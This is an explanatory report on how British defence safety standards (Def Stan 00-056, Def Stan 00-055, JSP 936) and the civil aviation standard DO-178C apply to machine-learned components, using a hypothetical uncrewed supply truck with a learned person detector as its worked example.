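# Goal-based safety cases for military machine learning under rapid acquisition

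## What a safety case is and why learned components strain it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In British defence, the supplier commonly writes much of it, and a named official relies on it when deciding whether people may work with or near the system. The Ministry of Defence's *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (2018), a primer for staff and contractors, describes the safety case as the cornerstone of system safety in the department. Simple equipment can do without one. *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), the edition of the ministry's safety policy in force until September 2026, explains that a plain risk assessment may not be enough for an aircraft, a ship or a weapon system because the risks of a complex system add up and affect one another.

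Engineers developed the safety case method for machinery and later for hand-written software. Some military systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It is unclear whether the old form of argument fits such a part, and even less clear whether a supplier can complete the argument in the months that fast acquisition allows.

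### Hazard, requirement and acceptable risk

A hypothetical uncrewed truck carries supplies around a base and forward among troops. A learned detector finds people in images from the truck's forward-facing camera, and the truck must stop for anyone in its path.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to death or injury. The truck's main hazard is that it keeps driving at someone it should have stopped for, or "hits a person" for short, although strictly the collision is the accident. The distinction is useful because, as the Ministry of Defence's primer explains, an accident needs a sequence of events, and a break anywhere in the sequence prevents it. For example, the person might jump clear, or a switch in the bumper might cut the drive. The primer also separates physical from functional safety. A hot exhaust pipe is a physical hazard, which an inspector can find by looking at the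 truck. The detector cannot burn or crush anybody, so its danger is functional and depends entirely on what the truck does with its output.

A safety requirement is a property that a system or component must have to control a hazard. For the truck, suppose the requirement is that it fails to stop for a person in its path no more than 10⁻⁵ times per operating hour, or once in 100,000 hours. This figure is only an illustration, and no standard sets it. A truck that runs 2,000 hours a year at exactly that rate fails 0.02 times a year. If 200 people share the exposure equally and every failure kills one of them, each has a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed per year. The historical averages in the primer are 1 in 9,200 for people who mine or quarry fuel and 1 in 17,000 for construction workers. The target is therefore not excessively strict, particularly as a single machine should account for only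 a fraction of a worker's total risk.

Meeting the numerical target is not enough, because British policy also requires the risk to be ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever controls the activity must reduce the risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a second sensor would halve a truck's collisions at modest cost, the risk without it is not ALARP, even if the truck meets the target. An ALARP risk can still be high, so whether it is tolerable must be judged separately. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), only an accountable person, the named official responsible, may make these two judgements.

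### Claim, argument and evidence

The usual anatomy of a safety case has three layers. For the truck, much simplified, they look like this:

A safety case for a truck that brakes automatically for people might claim that, on a particular base, the truck fails to stop for a person no more than 10⁻⁵ times per operating hour. The argument for this claim is that the detector finds people early enough, the brakes then stop the truck short of them, and no other software can cancel the braking command. The evidence for the argument is the detector's results on test pictures from the base, brake trials with the truck loaded and empty, and analysis of the control code.

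The middle layer explains why the test results bear on the claim, which test reports alone cannot do. It also lets a critic see what is missing. For example, the argument above does not address a camera lens covered in mud.

Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, described how Britain's civil aviation regulator applied this structure to air traffic software in draft rules called SW01. They distinguished direct evidence, which bears on the claim, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is credible. For example, a count of the people the detector missed is direct evidence, while proof that the test pictures resemble the base and were labelled correctly is backing evidence. Much of the difficulty with a learned component lies in the backing evidence.

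Penny and colleagues drew on tests, service experience and analysis. For the more dangerous functions they expected a second, independent argument, partly because a single source of evidence may not be enough. They wrote that testing is convincing only up to about 10⁵ hours between failures. The truck's illustrative target is at that limit.

A case must also address counter-evidence, meaning evidence that a safety requirement may not be met. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, advises that assessors who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. A case built only from favourable results can be neat but wrong, as the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 showed.

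### From prescribed methods to stated goals

The kind of standard determines who decides what goes into the argument. A prescriptive standard lists the activities the supplier must carry out and the outputs it must produce. A goal-based standard states what must be shown and lets the supplier choose the method, which the supplier must then justify. Penny and colleagues give the example of a cliff edge, where a prescriptive rule would require a rail one metre high and a goal-based rule would require only that people do not fall off.

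They found three faults in prescriptive rules. First, a supplier who has followed all the rules has met its legal duty, so if an accident follows, the blame falls on the rules and the people who wrote them. Second, the rules are based on past experience, which may not suit a new design and may even make it more dangerous. Third, the rules reflect best practice when they were written, so in a fast-moving field they can end up forbidding better methods. All three objections apply with some force to machine learning, where a list of approved techniques would quickly become outdated.

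Goals are harder to assess than specific requirements, however. An inspector can measure a rail, but deciding whether an argument about falling is good enough takes judgement. The organisations making and assessing the argument both need people capable of that judgement.

On 5 April 1991 the British Ministry of Defence issued two interim standards, Def Stan 00-55 for safety-related software and Def Stan 00-56 for safety management in general. *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, explains that engineers had once been able to judge the hazards of a simple mechanism by examining it, because they could see how it worked, and that software was ending this. The ministry later issued fuller versions, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996) and *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). Standards of that generation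 tied the required development process to the seriousness of the risk. Developers then showed that software was fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard they had followed, as Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observed of software safety standards generally in *Software Safety Arguments*.

McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* records that suggestions for change came from firms that had used the standards and from the ministry's own review programme. The result was Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56, dated 17 December 2004. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (2005), the ministry stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases with explicit arguments. Hamilton saw the greatest gain in flexibility for systems with commercial off-the-shelf components. This is because a firm that buys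 a finished component cannot go back and develop it by a military procedure. Hamilton also expected trouble while suppliers and buyers learned the new skills.

The British Ministry of Defence declared its software standard, Def Stan 00-55, obsolete on 29 April 2005. Many expected Def Stan 00-56 to provide software guidance in its place. That guidance "proved elusive" (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*), and 00-55 remained among the most frequently downloaded defence standards, so the ministry decided to bring it back. By June 2015 a new interim issue of 00-55 had appeared, now covering "programmable elements", the British defence term for software or programmable hardware in a system. The ministry confirmed in a bulletin that the latest issue of 00-56 kept the goal-based approach.

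The Ministry of Defence reissued Def Stan 00-56 in 2007, to make it clearer and remove the "interim" label, and again in 2014, 2015 and 2017. The current version, Issue 8 of 14 October 2023, is numbered 00-056. Its main change was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. This makes the contract stricter without restoring a fixed list of methods. The ministry's wider policy, *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System* (2026), also still describes its approach as goal-based and avoids prescription where possible.

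Freedom to choose a method helps a supplier who has one, but where engineers have not yet agreed on a method, a goal alone can leave supplier and buyer equally unsure what would count as enough. The episode of the missing software guidance illustrates this problem.

### How a component learns from data

The truck's detector is built by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Engineers collect many thousands of pictures, and people mark where each person appears, to produce the training data. The detector is a mathematical function of fixed form with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in the brightness and colour of every point in a picture and outputs a set of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person.

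At first the weights are arbitrary and the boxes land anywhere. The training program compares the output with the human marks, computes a number for the size of the error (the loss), and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, if *xᵢ* is a picture, *yᵢ* the marks on it, *f* the function, *w* the weights and *L* the loss, training searches for weights that make the average

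(1/*N*) Σ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ*, *w*), *yᵢ* )

small over all *N* training pictures. Engineers then freeze the trained weights and install them in the truck.

A low average on the training pictures proves little, because the function may have fitted the peculiarities of those pictures. Engineers therefore keep back separate test data. Dstl compares testing on the training data to an exam in which the student already has the answers. The test pictures must also represent the truck's operating domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, light, traffic and threat in which it is meant to work. A test result applies to the truck only to the extent that the pictures resemble that domain.

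### Where the argument comes under strain

**No written specification of behaviour.** The requirement on the truck is clear, and engineers can add figures to it, such as finding a standing adult at 40 metres. But they cannot write down the rule that separates the pixels of a person from those of a tarpaulin thrown over a crate, so they train a detector on pictures instead. The pictures stand in for the missing rule, and Dstl accordingly treats training data as a partial expression of the requirements. Ten thousand pictures of soldiers walking do not establish how the detector should classify a soldier asleep under a camouflage net. In a conventional project, a reviewer might notice such an omission by reading the specification. Here the reviewer has to notice that a kind of picture is missing from an enormous collection. The safety objectives in SW01, by comparison, include showing that the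 software requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for safety.

Learned components have no readable path from requirement to code. In hand-written software, a reviewer can trace "brake when the bumper switch closes" to particular lines and check them. SW01 makes this traceability an objective of its own, along with showing that the rest of the software does no harm. DO-178C, civil aviation's software standard, also relies on tracing. A reviewer can read the person detector's code and find no faults, but that code only does arithmetic on the weights, and the same lines could run a cat detector. The ability to detect people is spread across the weights, and no single weight corresponds to "stop for a kneeling person". As a result, according to Dstl's guide, assessors can still produce individual pieces of evidence for the safety case, but the pieces do not fit together as well as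 they would for a traditional system.

**A learned component's performance depends on the data it meets in use.** Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 1 per cent of people by day and 10 per cent at dusk. If 95 per cent of the test pictures show daylight and the rest show dusk, the overall miss rate in the test is 1.45 per cent. If a unit then moves half its supplies at dusk, the miss rate will be 5.5 per cent, nearly four times as high, though nobody has altered the truck or made a mistake in the test.

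This last strain is partly an old one. A safety case is by definition tied to a given environment, and brakes that hold on gravel may slide on ice. But brake engineers know to measure friction and can calculate from it. No comparable theory lists all the changes that matter for a detector, and a new uniform pattern might matter more than heavy rain. A crewed truck also has a driver who notices that conditions have changed. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a set of lecture slides, includes who or what handles a departure from the specified operating environment among the challenges of autonomous systems. Military use makes such departures likely, since commanders regroup equipment for new tasks and an enemy has good reason to upset the conditions the supplier assumed.

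### Three senses of "can be written"

People who disagree about whether anyone can write a safety case for the truck sometimes mean different things by "can".

A careful reading of the British requirements can settle whether they permit a safety case for a component without a conventional specification. A goal-based standard is more likely to permit one, but the argument that the component is safe would still have to be made.

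The evidence supports the case in another sense. The supplier needs enough tests, analysis and protective design to justify the claim about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, however the standard is worded. The standard may admit a claim that no affordable trial could establish.

Finally, the supplier must be able to finish the case in time. Even a sound argument that needs three years of driving is no use to a unit that needs the truck in nine months. In its 2018 primer, the Ministry of Defence holds that safety work is still necessary for equipment bought as an urgent operational requirement, even if staff must compress it. It adds that such equipment often lowers the risks troops already face, so having it can be part of making those risks ALARP. If the truck would take drivers off a road under fire, spending months on its safety case also puts lives at risk.

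## What British defence standards require of a learned component

A British supplier of the uncrewed truck would work under two defence standards. Def Stan 00-056 covers the safety of the whole vehicle and requires a safety case. Def Stan 00-055 covers programmable elements, which include the person detector because it runs as software. Regulators of particular kinds of equipment publish further guidance, and a 2024 directive binds the ministry's own staff when they buy or use artificial intelligence. None of these texts bans learned components outright. It is harder to establish what the supplier must produce in place of a conventional specification, because the relevant passages are scattered through notes and annexes.

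### The safety case clauses

The Ministry of Defence requires the safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" in clause 10.2 of Def Stan 00-056. That wording applies regardless of how engineers produced the system. The supplier must provide verification and validation evidence for every safety requirement, and must justify its methods of hazard analysis, design and safety analysis. Because the standard is goal-based, a supplier may train a detector instead of programming one if it can defend the choice.

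Clause 10.2.10 requires diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. For a learned component, evidence is usefully diverse only when its sources are unlikely to share a fault. Suppose the people who marked the truck's pictures habitually overlooked soldiers lying on the ground. The detector would learn to ignore such soldiers, and the test would not count the misses, because the soldiers are unmarked in the test pictures too. Another 50,000 pictures marked by the same team would repeat the mistake, but a trial with dummies laid across the track would expose it.

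Clause 9.10 also requires engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence, meaning evidence that undermines the safety case. The supplier must name its most effective methods for this in the safety management plan, which sets out who will do which safety tasks and when. The notes to the clause state a general preference for tests over analysis. The sources of counter-evidence they list include accidents, incidents, changes in the operating environment and the engineering process itself. A supplier that dropped the dusk pictures from its test set without saying so would therefore breach the clause, even if every figure it reported was correct.

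One of these notes concerns autonomous systems, which may behave unexpectedly because of the way they work. The supplier must analyse such behaviour and decide whether it belongs to the design or is counter-evidence. For example, if the truck brakes hard for a shadow, the detector may have learned to find people partly by their shadows and could therefore miss them under an overcast sky. If nobody is hurt, the supplier may be tempted to record a false alarm without investigating further. Engineers cannot find the cause by reading the detector's code and have to infer it from more experiments, so following this short note may take the supplier a good deal of work.

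Where evidence falls short, clause 10.3.3 requires the safety case report (the summary for the officials who rely on the case) to give a rationale for operating the system anyway and explain how to mitigate the remaining risk. Suppose the truck drives for 500 hours in trials and never fails to stop for a person. That result is consistent with the truck's illustrative requirement of one failure in 100,000 hours, but the trial is far too short to prove that the truck meets it. The supplier may still submit the report, perhaps arguing that the truck will move at walking pace on a fenced route. A supplier with no rationale should take the problem to the ministry, so that the accountable person and the safety committee can help.

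Two failures in those 500 hours would instead give the supplier evidence that the truck does not meet its requirement. Clause 9.5 requires at least one mitigation strategy for each hazard affected by such a shortfall, so far as is reasonably practicable. It ranks eliminating the hazard first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as a fence. Warning signs and other instructions to staff, protective clothing and monitoring rank lower.

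### Which clauses the ministry can relax

The Ministry of Defence may tailor Def Stan 00-056 to a contract by replacing, relaxing, waiving or adding clauses. Part 2 of the standard, which contains guidance on complying with Part 1, marks how far each clause can be tailored and states that tailoring can be particularly effective where there is an urgent operational need.

| Clause of Part 1 | What the supplier must do | Open to tailoring? |
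|---|---|---|
| 5.5.2 | Keep records that let others review and repeat the safety work | Mandatory |
| 9.4.1 | Trace each safety requirement to its source and back | Mandatory |
| 9.10.2 | Do engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence | Partly; a third party may do it |
| 10.2.5 | Give evidence for the verification and validation of all safety requirements | Mandatory |
| 10.2.10 | Provide diverse evidence | Yes |
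| 10.2.12 | Justify the methods used | Yes |
| 10.3.3 | Explain evidence shortfalls and mitigate the remaining risk | Mandatory |

The ministry will still consider a robust and justified reason for departing from a mandatory clause. The split between mandatory and waivable clauses is nonetheless awkward for a learned component, because the supplier must always explain gaps in its evidence, but the ministry may waive the clause that protects the safety case against a single flawed data set. Under a note in Part 1, the ministry can agree to remove a requirement only if the supplier shows that this would not adversely affect safety or the evidence for it. A supplier that wanted to rely on one collection of images would struggle to show that.

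### What the notes add about machine learning

The Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 addresses machine learning in its notes, not in its numbered requirements. The notes are meant to help suppliers meet the requirements, and their legal force is a little unclear. The standard defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation, but several notes use "must", which the same clause does not define. A supplier would be unwise to treat these notes as optional, because it could hardly meet the mandatory clauses without following them.

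The most important notes concern traceability. Clause 9.4.1 requires a two-way trace between each safety requirement and its source, such as a hazard or a law. The truck's supplier can trace in both directions between the requirement "Find a standing adult at 40 metres" and the hazard that the truck hits a person. It cannot trace the requirement down to the model's weights. A note to clause 9.3 says that tracking requirements directly into the implementation may not be possible in machine learning applications. The supplier must then maintain the intent of the requirement and record its approach in the safety management plan. A note to clause 9.4 adds that the supplier must provide "alternative arguments" so that the hazard log, the running record of hazards and their controls, remains valid.

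These two notes largely answer the question of permission. Under them, an assessor cannot reject the detector simply because nobody can point to the lines of code that recognise a kneeling soldier, and must consider whether the substitute argument is good enough. Neither note describes what such an argument should contain or how strong it must be.

Record-keeping is a more practical difficulty. Clause 5.5.2 requires an information set, meaning all the data behind the design and its analysis, that is complete enough for others to review and repeat the safety work. For ordinary software this might mean the source code, the tools that built it and the test results. For the detector it would also include the pictures, their labels, the training program and its settings. As an invented example, suppose there are two million pictures of three megabytes each, which occupy six terabytes. If the supplier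 issues a new version every month for ten years and keeps a full copy of the data each time, the archive grows to 720 terabytes. Storing only the changes would save most of that space, but the supplier would then have to prove that it can reconstruct any past version. A note to the clause calls for early planning with the ministry for systems with large, fast-changing data sets, including those with machine learning components.

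Other notes concern the system in use. Remote systems may have accidents or near misses that nobody notices, so automated logging and analysis are vital. A driver would probably report nearly hitting a soldier at night, but the truck has no driver to do so. Artificial intelligence may also pass probabilities to the equipment around it. For example, the detector might give a shape a score of 0.7 for being a person, and the braking software has to act on that score. The ministry expects such uncertainty to make the command summary more important. This short document gives the commanding officer the limits of safe use and the assumptions behind them.

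### Six objectives for programmable elements

Def Stan 00-055 goes a level deeper, to the software and programmable hardware themselves. Its current form is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), or Part 1 Issue 5, published on 28 July 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions also known as DCOP 109, lists the six objectives that a supplier must achieve. In slightly simplified form, they are:

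1. Define safety requirements that manage the programmable element's contribution to hazards.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
3. Demonstrate that the element satisfies them.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including hazards from generating and using data.
5. Establish confidence in all this in proportion to the element's contribution to risk.
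6. Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour.

A learned component can in principle meet all six objectives. Objective 2 concerns the intent of a requirement, so it allows a safety argument that does not go through the code line by line. Objective 4 includes data in the safety work. The first difficulty is objective 5, because a supplier needs some way to judge how much confidence a given training process justifies.

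Objective 6 seems to be a later addition. *Benign Software* (2014), a short UK Ministry of Defence leaflet, gave only five principles for the integrity of programmable elements. The word "adaptive" can mislead here, because British military aviation guidance uses it for systems that adjust their behaviour from real-time feedback. In that sense, a truck that altered its weights after each day's driving would be adaptive, but one with frozen weights would not, even though it learned its behaviour from data. A supplier that freezes the model therefore avoids most of objective 6 but must still satisfy the other five.

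### How a supplier adopts an open standard

The UK Ministry of Defence has no military standard of its own for developing software, so under Def Stan 00-055 the supplier proposes an "open standard", usually a civil one, to define the development process. According to DCOP 109, the ministry expects the parties to settle this before they sign the contract. The supplier explains how the chosen standard will fulfil the objectives and how it will deal with any differences. Independent evaluators then check the proposal against the adoption rules in an annex to Def Stan 00-055 and advise the accountable person, who decides whether to agree.

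Def Stan 00-055 has already done this evaluation for three families of standards. The first is the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for electronic safety systems. The second is DO-178B and DO-178C, which cover airborne software, and the third is DO-254, which covers airborne electronic hardware. Suppliers use both airborne families with ARP4754, a guide to developing whole aircraft systems. A supplier that follows the adoption instructions for one of the three families can skip the separate evaluation.

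This shortcut is of limited use for a learned component because all three standards were written for conventional software and hardware. DO-178C, for example, depends on tracing code to requirements. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on Def Stan 00-056 lists artificial intelligence among the subjects on which open standards may fall short. The supplier must use additional safety requirements to close the gap between a civil standard and military needs, which the ministry calls the "military delta".

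The guidance suggests four ways to do so. The supplier can work to a higher integrity level within the chosen standard, test to more demanding criteria, submit the work to more independent review, or add redundancy and diversity so that less depends on the critical component. These would not be equally helpful for the truck. A higher integrity level would make the code that multiplies the weights more reliable, but it would not help the detector recognise a soldier under a net. More testing and review might reveal that weakness, and a second, different sensor might prevent the collision.

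The supplier could instead propose a newer standard designed for machine learning. That would suit the detector better but require more paperwork, because the proposal would have to go through the full evaluation and the supplier would also have to demonstrate that the standard represents current good practice.

The two requirements that suppliers most often overlook before the contract, according to DCOP 109, are agreement on the open standard and agreement on the extent and depth of the safety evidence. Without the second agreement, DCOP 109 warns, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. If the truck's supplier overlooks this step, it has much less industry custom to fall back on than a supplier of ordinary software.

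### Munitions and aircraft

A learned component that recognises people could be used in a guided munition or an uncrewed aircraft. Its supplier would then deal with two British regulators that take different approaches.

In DCOP 109, the UK Ministry of Defence describes a rigorous development process as the "only viable method" of mitigating hazards that software bugs cause in munitions. The reasoning is sound for conventional software. Unlike wear, which appears at random, bugs enter early, through poorly captured requirements or mistakes in turning a design into code, and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Most programs are too complex to test completely, so testing cannot prove that no bugs remain. The developer must therefore avoid introducing them, and take more care when the possible consequences are worse.

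The code does not mention machine learning, and its account of why software fails applies only partly to a trained detector. A frozen detector also fails systematically, since the same picture will produce the same miss. But the miss need not come from a programming error, and there may be no faulty line to repair. The code's rigorous process is meant to ensure that software accurately reflects its requirements, but nobody has written down the rule for recognising a person. One could read "development process" broadly, to include collecting and labelling pictures and training the model. The code then makes good sense for a learned component, but none of the three pre-adopted standards sets out what rigour in those activities would involve.

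The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* as regulatory notice RN/2025/04 on 10 October 2025. The notice treats artificial intelligence as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, in that the result needs enough evidence of the right kind. But it also finds significant differences in low-level requirements and their verification, and concludes that it is "not currently possible to be prescriptive" about resolving them without architectural mitigation. The authority cannot yet tell suppliers how to make the component trustworthy by itself, so the surrounding system has to provide some of the protection.

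The authority therefore advises that early applications use well-suited training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, and that the model then stay fixed and operate within a defined domain. Designers should also make safety less dependent on the model, for instance by adding conventionally built safety monitors that bound the behaviour of the whole system. The authority expects adaptive systems to pose significant certification challenges until engineers better understand how to assure them. For uncrewed aircraft outside full certification, it scales its scrutiny to the risk to people. It suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches for these aircraft where an adaptive system leaves an assurance deficit, meaning there is less confidence than the safety claim needs.

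The two regulators agree more than their wording suggests. The Military Aviation Authority also regards exhaustive testing as infeasible and no substitute for proper development assurance. DCOP 109 addresses hazards from bugs, so it need not imply that a separate safety device is useless, especially as Def Stan 00-056 ranks engineering controls well above instructions and monitoring. The regulators differ mainly over components for which no adequate development standard exists. A strict reader of DCOP 109 might conclude that the hazards of such a component cannot be mitigated, whereas the aviation notice expressly provides for this situation. If a supplier cannot demonstrate compliance because suitable standards are lacking or the system is too unpredictable, under the notice it should still gather evidence from trials, testing and analysis, monitor performance for counter-evidence, and acknowledge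 and mitigate the possibility of anomalous behaviour.

The aviation approach is the more convincing of the two for learned components because it does not assume a process that nobody has yet agreed on. However, a detector with reduced criticality may have to hand over to a simple sensor that stops the truck whenever it detects a bush, which would remove much of the reason for buying the detector.

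### The directive on artificial intelligence

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its most detailed demands in a policy directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. The directive applies to all defence projects that include AI, with a few exceptions such as ordinary search engines. It names Def Stan 00-055 as the primary standard for software and notes that machine learning is the only kind of AI the standard currently addresses. The standard therefore covers the truck's detector better than it would cover a planning program built on another technique.

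JSP 936 comes nearest to defining the "alternative arguments" of Def Stan 00-056. It describes tracing system requirements to high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do, and then to low-level ones, which state how. With machine learning, the trace is often lost at the low level. The supplier should still trace every requirement that engineers can break down in the usual way. For the rest, someone must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirements must also state the operating context, including the distribution of the training and test data. The truck's supplier would have to declare what share of its pictures shows dusk, and a unit that planned to move half its supplies at dusk could see the mismatch before it started.

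The directive also requires verification data, kept apart from the training and test data. Developers use test data to judge when they have trained the model enough, so their choices gradually adapt to it. A separate team therefore checks the finished model on verification data, which should if possible come from a separate collection and include cases on and beyond the edge of the operating domain. Verification and validation must cover the whole domain, including realistic rare cases, and must demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it. For the truck, the team might cover the lens with mud and check that the vehicle stops.

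When a project buys a civil robot or autonomous vehicle that contains artificial intelligence, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the project to identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for, and to test for any loss of performance. For example, a detector that works well on pedestrians in a warehouse may not have been trained or tested on people who wear camouflage or try to deceive it.

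JSP 936 also allows assurance to take account of the whole system, and some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result remains acceptable. Where artificial intelligence replaces a human decision, the supplier may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The truck's supplier could therefore compare the detector with a tired driver instead of a perfect one, although it would need figures for how often drivers fail to stop. In some applications, however, imprecise requirements, poor traceability and unpredictable behaviour will present too much risk, and the ministry's staff must not adopt artificial intelligence for them. The directive does not specify how much risk is too much.

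These rules apply to the supplier indirectly. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, while the supplier's contract requires it to follow Def Stan 00-056. Clause 5.2.2 of that standard requires the contractor to work with the ministry to identify and agree the relevant policy. The parties can then turn JSP 936's rules on data into safety requirements for the truck. If the buying team neglects this step, the supplier may fulfil its contract while the ministry's staff still fail to meet their own policy.

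In the cover note to the November 2024 version, the ministry described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. It said that projects that could not yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Part 2, with the detailed guidance, was to follow. In the meantime, staff had preliminary material such as question sets for assurance and a template for describing a model. The ministry also committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

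### Permission without a threshold

British defence standards permit a safety case for the truck. Def Stan 00-056 leaves the choice of method to the supplier, provides for the loss of traceability and allows a report to go forward with gaps in its evidence. A trained model could in principle satisfy every objective of Def Stan 00-055. An assessor who rejected the detector merely because its behaviour came from data would be misreading the standards.

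Objective 5 requires confidence in proportion to risk, but nobody has defined how much is enough for a learned component. For conventional software, the supplier works out how severe the hazard is, and the open standard converts that severity into an integrity level and a set of activities. Independent evaluators can then check whether the supplier carried them out. For a trained detector, the supplier still works out the severity, but the standards already adopted have no equivalent set of activities for choosing images or training weights.

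The gap is widest where the learned component has no backup. In its guidance on integrity, the Ministry of Defence states that if designers cannot avoid a single point of failure, they must develop that element to the integrity level of the most severe hazard it could cause. If the detector is the truck's only means of finding people in time, its supplier must reach a level that the pre-adopted standards do not define for training. The Ministry also recommends placing the highest integrity requirements on simple elements and avoiding reliance on complex ones. The standards therefore make it easier to argue that a truck is safe if it combines a modest detector with a dependable conventional stop than if it relies entirely on the detector.

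A similar problem affects the ALARP judgement. Under Def Stan 00-056, an ALARP demonstration normally starts from established good practice, and the supplier then adds further measures. Good practice for learned detectors is still forming, unlike that for brakes, which is well documented, so the supplier has to build part of the baseline against which others will judge its detector.

In practice, the supplier and the accountable person have to agree what evidence will count before work begins on each contract, because the standard does not specify it. Two accountable persons could reasonably set different thresholds for the same detector. A more prescriptive standard would remove that uncertainty, but the ministry would first have to know what to require.

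## Why DO-178C does not fit a trained model, and what civil aviation is adding

DO-178C is civil aviation's standard for airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the equivalent text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly.

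Military programmes use DO-178C because military aircraft cross civil airspace, many of them derive from civil types, and the firms that build their electronics already have staff, tools and records organised around it. In Britain, a supplier that follows the adoption instructions in Def Stan 00-055 can also use DO-178C without a separate evaluation. The standard is closer to prescriptive than goal-based, because most of its objectives concern the documents, code and tests that the developer must produce and check.

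### How DO-178C builds confidence in code

Before looking at the software, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst effect sets the design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
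| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major: much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly reduced safety margins | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The uncrewed truck's software can illustrate the method, even though the truck is not an aircraft. Suppose the truck must stop within two metres if its bumper touches something. The developer turns this system requirement into a high-level requirement: "command full braking within 50 milliseconds of the bumper switch closing". The developer then refines this into a low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information: "read the switch every 10 milliseconds and, after two closed readings in a row, set the brake output to maximum". The programmer then writes a few lines of code that do this.

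Reviewers trace these steps downwards to confirm that nobody has forgotten a requirement, and upwards to confirm that the code does only what the requirements call for. If a programmer had added a line that releases the brakes when the battery runs low, the upward trace would expose it, because it would trace to no requirement.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. This measure is structural coverage. Suppose the truck brakes if the bumper switch closes, or if the detector reports a person while the truck is moving. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and one test in which the truck brakes may be enough. Decision coverage also requires a test in which it does not brake. Modified condition/decision coverage requires the tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself:

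| Test | Bumper closed | Person reported | Truck moving | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the detector's report, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the truck is moving, and tests 2 and 4 only in the bumper switch. Four tests are therefore enough, whereas testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, 11 tests are typically enough, instead of 1,024.

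Coverage is mainly useful for revealing problems. If some code has not run after all the requirements-based tests are complete, then a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a very small neural network decides whether the truck brakes for a shape ahead. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1: *h*, for how tall and upright the shape is, and *m*, for how much it has moved since the last picture. Training has produced these formulas:

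*a* = max(0, 2*h* + *m* − 1)

*b* = max(0, *h* − 2*m*)

*s* = *a* − 2*b* − 0.5

The truck brakes if *s* is greater than 0. The training pictures happened to include many fence posts and no sentries, so *b* responds to tall, still objects and counts against braking.

| Shape | *h* | *m* | *a* | *b* | *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking soldier | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.1 | Brakes |
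| Crate | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | Drives on |
| Sentry standing still | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.5 | Drives on |

Suppose the supplier tests only the walking soldier and the crate, and the truck behaves correctly both times. These two tests run every line of code and cover both outcomes of each "max" and of the braking decision. Since each decision has only one condition, the tests also achieve the modified condition/decision coverage required at level A, but they don't reveal that the truck would run over the sentry.

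Changing the −2 in the last formula to 0 raises the sentry's score to 0.3, and the truck stops. Both original tests still pass with full coverage, and the program's logic is unchanged. Coverage cannot distinguish the dangerous network from the safer one because they differ only in a number.

Larger networks make the problem worse. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case, perhaps a completely black picture, can give 100 per cent coverage. Coverage analysis can no longer find unwanted behaviour by looking for unexecuted code, because the same multiplications produce both good and bad results.

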